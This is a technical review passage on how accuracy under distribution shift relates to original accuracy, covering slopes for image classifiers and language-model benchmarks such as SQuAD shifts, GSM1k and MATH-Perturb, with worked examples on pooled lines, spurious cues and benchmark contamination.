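1. Choose about 20 shifts of different kinds, each with at least 10,000 labelled images. Include noise and blur, because both lower accuracy but fall on opposite sides of the covariance definition.
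2. Fix the input representation. Raw pixels are the safest choice, since they don't depend on a trained network. Estimate the training directions from all training images, and use the original test set as the baseline for the variance along them.
3. Classify every shift as hard, easy or neither. Calculate the predicted slope where the theory gives one, and publish the list before testing any model.
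4. Measure example difficulty separately, with viewing times or with item response models fitted to other classifiers. Without this, a steep slope on a hard shift could come from a narrower spread of difficulty.
5. Train random-feature models that differ only in width, all with more features than training examples. Then train a varied group of ordinary networks. Fit slopes for squared error and for accuracy, on the percentage-point and probit scales.
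6. Compare the slopes with the published list, and repeat the comparison among shifts with similar accuracy drops.

The sample size in the first step is large enough to detect moderate effects. Suppose one model leads another by ten points and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the images. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the lead is about 0.4 points, so a slope of 1.2 would be clearly distinguishable from one, but a slope of 1.03 would not. If slopes fell above or below one at random, at least 15 of 20 shifts would match the list only about 2% of the time. Closely related corruptions should count as one shift in this calculation.

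Blur would best distinguish the two explanations. If the covariance rule carries over from squared error to accuracy, the slope in percentage points should be at most one, because blur removes variance from weak directions. If the limits of the accuracy scale cause the pattern, the slope should be above one for accurate models, because blur lowers their accuracy.

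## Language tasks, differently trained models and curved trends

Almost all the slopes so far come from image classifiers that share a training set. Language models answer questions, and each usually has its own training data. Their scores show whether slopes outside image classification are also above one on harder test sets and below one on easier ones. Some shifts, in both images and text, have no single slope.

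### New questions for reading-comprehension models

In SQuAD, a model reads a passage from Wikipedia and marks the words that answer a question. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* repeated the original procedure to build test sets from four sources of passages, and tested more than 100 models. Some of the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each test set, after practising on 500 training questions. They averaged an F1 score of 95.1 on the original questions, the same as the best model.

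| Source of the passages | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope across models, F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The slope is steeper where the average drop is larger. This is expected for accurate models because the scale is bounded. On the probit scale, all four slopes are below one. Each test set has only one human average, so a slope can't be calculated for people.

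The new Wikipedia set is an exception to the simple split, because models score lower on it but its slope is below one. A lower ceiling on the new set is a more likely cause than tuning to the original test set, since people, who had not tuned anything, lost even more points than the average model. The weakest model in the study's summary scores 77.2 on the original set and 76.5 on the new one, while people score 95.1 and 92.4. A line between these two points has a slope of 0.89, close to the measured 0.92. The case refutes the claim that every harder test set has a slope above one in F1 points, but not the explanation based on the limits of the scale, which applies only when both test sets have similar ceilings.

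People and XLNet, the best SQuAD model, both score 95.1 on the original questions, but on Amazon reviews people score 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. The reviews are therefore not much harder for a careful reader. The researchers also checked whether the new sets contain more questions of difficult kinds, sorting them by answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required. Reweighting the original scores to match the mix of questions in each new set explained little of the drop.

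### Freshly written arithmetic problems

Language models are trained on text from across the internet, which may include the test questions. A model trained on those questions can memorize the answers, which raises its accuracy on the original test but not on new questions. This can change the slope even if the old and new questions are equally hard.

Suppose that model A would score 50% and model B 80% on both the original and shifted test sets. If leaked questions raise A's accuracy on the original set to 58%, the slope becomes 30/22, or 1.36. If they raise B's to 88% instead, the slope is 30/38, or 0.79. Whether the slope is above or below one then depends only on which model saw the questions.

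Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried to hold difficulty constant. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8k, a public collection of arithmetic word problems. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones. The new problems therefore seem no harder for people.

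The team also tested two models whose training data are older than GSM8k and found almost no difference between their scores on the old and new test sets. This is a weak check because such models solve hardly any of the problems. GPT-2, for example, scores 0.9% on the old set and 0.7% on the new one.

Later models vary more in how much accuracy they lose. Yi-6B-Chat drops from 43.7% to 35.7%, while GPT-4o only drops from 93.1% to 92.9%. Models that assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test questions also tend to have larger drops (the squared rank correlation is 0.36), as one would expect if some had memorised questions.

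Zhang and colleagues list the accuracies of 63 models. A least-squares fit gives a slope of 1.00 on the percentage-point scale, with a 95% interval of about 0.98 to 1.03. With a different prompt, the slope is 1.01. The average drop is 2.1 points.

The slope is one across all models, but it is 0.90 for the 28 models whose two accuracies add up to less than 100% and 1.10 for the other 35. This pattern is expected on a slightly harder test set because accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Leaked test questions could also produce it if they inflate the scores of mid-range models most. The seven models with the highest original accuracy lose only 0.2 points on average. They should lose about two points if every model's probit fell by the same amount, set to match the average drop of 4.3 points among models between 40% and 70%. This suggests that leaks matter less for the best models,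 either because their developers removed the test questions or because the models can solve the problems without remembering them. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second reason. Mistral Large shows no sign of overfitting although the smaller Mistral models do, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

GSM1k neither supports nor refutes the split for hard shifts, because its problems are no harder for people and part of the accuracy drop seems to come from inflated scores on the original test set.

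### Altered competition problems

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the difficulty in *MATH-Perturb*. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and wrote two variants of each. In the simple variant, the original method still works, often with different numbers. In the hard variant, a small change to the wording makes the original method fail and requires a more difficult one. "Hard" here refers to the difficulty of the mathematics, not the covariance of the inputs.

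One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and those who present consecutively must sit next to each other. The answer falls from 1/12 to 1/36. In some attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

The table gives slopes calculated from the published accuracies of 18 models, with GSM1k for comparison. For *MATH-Perturb*, the weaker and stronger groups are the nine lowest and nine highest scorers on the original problems. For GSM1k, they are the groups of 28 and 35 models. All slopes are on the percentage-point scale.

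| New problems | Average drop | Slope, all models | Slope, weaker group | Slope, stronger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | 2.1 points | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| MATH, simple variants | 2.5 points | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| MATH, hard variants | 19.9 points | 0.95 | 0.43 | 1.34 |

On the hard variants, the models lose 20 points of accuracy on average, yet the overall slope is slightly below one. A single line fits these results badly because the slope is again below one at low accuracies and above one at high accuracies. The 95% intervals for the slope are about 0.1 to 0.8 for the weaker group of models and 1.15 to 1.5 for the stronger group, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. On the probit scale, the slopes across all 18 models are 1.01 for the simple variants and 0.95 for the hard ones.

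These results are evidence against any rule that a harder test set must have a slope above one in percentage points. They don't test the covariance rule, because it requires numerical inputs with a known training distribution. A language model could convert the problems into numbers, but the covariance would then depend on the model chosen.

The table of accuracies also helps show whether accuracy drops because the original problems leaked into training or because the variants are harder. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. Models are more likely to have seen the training problems, since developers often train on them. The simple variants lower average accuracy by 4.2 points on problems from the training set but by only 0.1 points on those from the test set. MetaMath-13B is an extreme case, dropping from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training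 problems. Familiarity with the exact problems seems to explain nearly all of the small average drop.

It explains much less of the drop on the hard variants, which is 21.0 points for training-set problems and 18.2 points for test-set problems. For the test-set problems alone, the slopes are 0.96 on the simple variants and 0.87 on the hard ones. The test-set problems are public too, so some models may have seen them.

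A model can also remember a method instead of an answer. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models on the hard variants, and attributed roughly 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying the old method where it no longer works. This looks more like unfamiliarity than difficulty, since the model can often do the mathematics but chooses the wrong approach. The percentages are rough because the samples are small and the researchers had to judge the cause of each error.

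Other benchmarks change problems by degrees. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes one with six levels of numerical changes, which would let researchers measure how the slope changes as the shift grows, much as they can with corruptions. The choice of models also affects the slope. The best models in the GSM1k and *MATH-Perturb* tables, from 2024 and early 2025, already exceed 90% on the original problems. Stronger models would cluster in the top right corner of the plot, where a few lucky answers can change the slope considerably.

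### Models with different training data

Miller and colleagues found precise lines among classifiers trained on the same images. There is less reason to expect a common line when the training data differ. Extra data may contain examples that resemble the shifted test set, and these can raise shifted accuracy much more than original accuracy. The model then lies above the line, meaning it has positive effective robustness.

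More data does not always have this effect. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* also tested models trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The best of them, Delphi, was well above the line and scored higher on the Reddit and Amazon questions than any model trained only on SQuAD. Many of the others stayed close to the line.

Miller and colleagues found the same variety among image classifiers. They fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet by training them further on images for the new task. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite photographs, the fine-tuned networks were more accurate on both test sets than networks trained from scratch but fell on the same line. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, the fine-tuned networks followed a different line, whose position also depended on a training setting that limits the size of the weights.

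The researchers suggest a reason but did not test it. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which may help a network recognise animals from a camera position missing from its wildlife training set. Satellite images are always taken from above, so experience with other angles helps little.

Networks without fine-tuning deviate more clearly from the usual trend. ImageNet includes the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so an ImageNet network can classify CIFAR-10 images without training on any. Such networks fall on a separate line on CIFAR-10.2, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Nothing in their training favours the original images over the new ones, so the smaller gap suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop. The remaining gap suggests that the new images are also somewhat harder for current networks.

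CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, can classify images from a written description of each class. Two CLIP models, tested without training on CIFAR-10, were slightly above the usual line but below the ImageNet networks' line. Lightly fine-tuning pre-trained models generally brought them closer to the usual line.

Andreassen and colleagues followed this change over time and found that pre-trained models lose effective robustness as fine-tuning makes them more accurate. A hypothetical example shows the effect on the slope. Suppose that the usual line is

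shifted accuracy = 1.2 × original accuracy − 20.

A pre-trained model starts at 60% original and 62% shifted accuracy, ten points above the line. Fine-tuning takes it to 90% and 88%, exactly on the line. It has gained 30 points on the original set and 26 on the shifted one, so the slope of its own path is 0.87 instead of 1.2. In general,

slope of the path = slope of the line − effective robustness lost ÷ original accuracy gained.

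For the same shift, a plot of one model at different stages of fine-tuning can therefore have a slope above 1 while a plot of finished models has a slope below 1, or vice versa.

The covariance theory also gives a reason for separate lines, because it defines hardness by comparing test inputs with training inputs. The same test set can therefore be hard for models trained on one dataset and easy for models trained on another. Sketches are unusual for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs but probably not for one trained on images from across the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale datasets cover so many kinds of image that they may include test domains meant to be unfamiliar. If models trained on such datasets deviate from the rule for hard and easy shifts, that doesn't refute the rule, because it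 assumes a single training distribution. The same limitation applies to the language models above, whose developers mostly keep their training data secret.

### Two lines pooled into one

If a plot includes models trained on two different datasets, a single fitted line may describe neither group. For example, standard models might follow a line with a slope of 0.8, while models with extra training data follow a parallel line 12 points higher.

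| | Original accuracies | Shifted accuracies | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 60%, 70%, 80% | 48%, 56%, 64% | 0.80 |
| Models with extra data | 70%, 80%, 90% | 68%, 76%, 84% | 0.80 |
| All six models | | | 1.13 |

Within each group, a gain of ten points on the original test set comes with a gain of only eight on the shifted one. The pooled slope is above one because the models with extra data are better on both test sets. Since every model does worse on the shifted set, the pooled slope could be mistaken for confirmation that harder test sets have slopes above one. The mistake would be easy to miss because the pooled line fits fairly well, with an R² of 0.82.

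The error can also go the other way. If the models with extra data had original accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% and stayed on the same higher line, the pooled slope would be 0.47. For two parallel lines with equally many models,

pooled slope = common slope + h × d ÷ (4 × variance of original accuracy),

where h is the height of the second line above the first and d is the second group's lead in average original accuracy. In the first example, h is 12, d is 10 and the variance is 91.7, so pooling adds 0.33. The error disappears if the two groups have the same average original accuracy.

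The *MATH-Perturb* results show how hard it is to avoid this problem with real models. Claude 3 Opus scores 41.9% on the original problems and 26.5% on the hard variants, while NuminaMath-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, scores 43.7% and 17.2%. The slope is 1.09 for the nine large proprietary models and 0.42 for the nine smaller open models. However, the proprietary models are also much more accurate, so the difference in slope could come from the accuracy scale, the training data or both. A better comparison would use models of each type over the same range of original accuracies.

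### Shifts with no common line

For some shifts, the accuracies of even models trained on the same data scatter too widely to give a meaningful slope. One example, described earlier, is Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, where the fit improves greatly if the noise has the same covariance as the images. Miller and colleagues also found that every type of corruption gives a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they leave the reason as an open question. The covariance rule predicts a line only for models that differ in width, so a poor fit across many kinds of classifier doesn't refute it, but such shifts can't be used to confirm it with ordinary networks either.

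Camelyon17 is more extreme. Models decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital not in the training data. The hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Among models with 95% original accuracy, shifted accuracy ranges from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

This range remains after averaging each model over ten runs, so chance differences between training runs do not explain it. Pre-training on ImageNet doesn't strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which artificially varies the training images, reduces the variation between models but does not remove it. It may make the models less sensitive to colour and other features that differ between hospitals.

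Similar images could also contribute, because many patches come from the same slide and a model that misjudges one tends to misjudge the others. If 10,000 patches carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, an accuracy of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points instead of 0.8. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of similar images on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few. Shifted accuracy varied much more when they did this to the test set than to the training set.

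Baek and colleagues fitted a slope well below one for Camelyon17, but the fit is too poor to count the dataset as a harder test set with a slope below one. Both explanations of the split concern the slope of a trend, so they cannot be tested on Camelyon17, which shows no clear trend.

### Curved trends between groups of images

In other cases, the points follow a clear curve. *Accuracy on the Curve* studied datasets in which most images of a class share a misleading cue, such as the usual background, and a minority lack it. Plotting models' accuracy on the minority against their accuracy on the majority produced a crescent that rose slowly at first and then steeply. The shape was similar across network types, training lengths and degrees of imbalance, and it curved more when the cue was more strongly tied to the class.

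A likely reason is that networks learn the cue first. The cue helps with the majority but not the minority, so early gains are mainly in the majority. Later gains must come from images where the cue fails.

Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the original test set and half of the shifted one. The next table shows a network's hypothetical gains in two phases of training.

| Phase | Gain on majority | Gain on minority | Gain on original set | Gain on shifted set | Slope |
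|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 points | 0 points | 9 points | 5 points | 0.56 |
| Late | 1 point | 10 points | 1.9 points | 5.5 points | 2.89 |

The shift is the same in both rows, so the test inputs alone cannot determine the slope. This refutes a broad version of the rule, in which each shift is either hard or easy for every group of models and so fixes the direction of their slopes. The theorem of Tripuraneni and colleagues is narrower. In their setting, the target has no preferred direction, so no part of the input can serve as a shortcut, and the linear trend compares fully trained models of different widths.

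Some of this curvature remains on the probit scale, so the accuracy scale cannot explain all of it either. The contested-share formula does not apply directly, because it assumes that contested images behave alike in both test sets, and here the network learns to classify the majority images earlier than the minority ones.

### When better models do worse

If the cue points to the wrong class on the shifted set, the slope can become negative. Suppose that a classifier follows the cue on a share w of the images and otherwise relies on the object itself, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. The cue is right for 90% of the original images but only 10% of the shifted ones. Then

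original accuracy = 80% + 10% × w

shifted accuracy = 80% − 70% × w.

As w rises from 0 to 0.5, original accuracy rises from 80% to 85% while shifted accuracy falls from 80% to 45%, a slope of −7. Choosing the model with the highest original accuracy would mean choosing the one that depends most on the cue.

Such a negative slope is impossible in the random-feature theory, because the theory's slope formula, (ω + I*)/(ω + I), contains only averages of quantities that are never negative. A negative trend therefore shows that the task or the group of models does not meet the theory's assumptions, not that the theory has misclassified a hard shift as easy.

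Negative trends may be more common than they appear in plots of whole test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher original accuracy do worse. Their method, OODSelect, found such groups in sets with a positive overall trend, and some groups contained more than half of the shifted images. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples from a second setting that the most accurate models often got wrong.

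The slope for a whole test set can be positive even when most of its images have a negative slope because, on the percentage-point scale, the overall slope is the average of the slopes for the set's parts, weighted by their size. If 55% of the images have a slope of −0.3 and the other 45% have a slope of 2, the overall slope is 0.74. People who mainly encounter the first kind of image would be worse off with the model that scores higher overall.

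OODSelect deliberately searches for these images, as Kaplun and colleagues did when they built CIFAR-10-Neg. With enough images to choose from, such a search will find some negative trends by chance, so the selected images need testing on models that were not used to select them. The team reports that the groups are semantically coherent, meaning that their images have something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The finding is consistent with the slopes measured on entire test sets, but it means that changing the mix of images can change or even reverse the slope without altering any single image.

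### What a line implies about a benchmark

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift can be used to tell whether a model relies on a misleading cue. They show that original and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation when these conditions hold. A benchmark for resistance to such cues that does show this correlation therefore probably lacks the harmful changes it is supposed to test. Researchers often take the correlation as good news instead, since it suggests that shortcuts which help on the original data rarely do harm elsewhere.

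In the cue example, if the cue were right for 85% of the shifted images instead of 10%, following it would still be better than relying on the object. Shifted accuracy would be 80% + 5% × w, and the models would lie on a line with a slope of 0.5. Every model that used the cue would do worse on the shifted set than on the original, but the model that used it most would still come first, even on a benchmark meant to expose that shortcut.

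*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits leading benchmarks and finds that most still show the positive trend. It recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break a familiar association. This criticism applies to benchmarks meant to test reliance on misleading cues. ImageNetV2, by contrast, is meant to show how models perform on newly collected photographs, so a linear trend is not a defect there.

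The criticism also affects how far the measured slopes generalise. A slope is easiest to report when the points form a clear line, and they tend not to when a shift makes misleading cues harmful. Published slopes therefore come disproportionately from shifts that leave such cues helpful or harmless.
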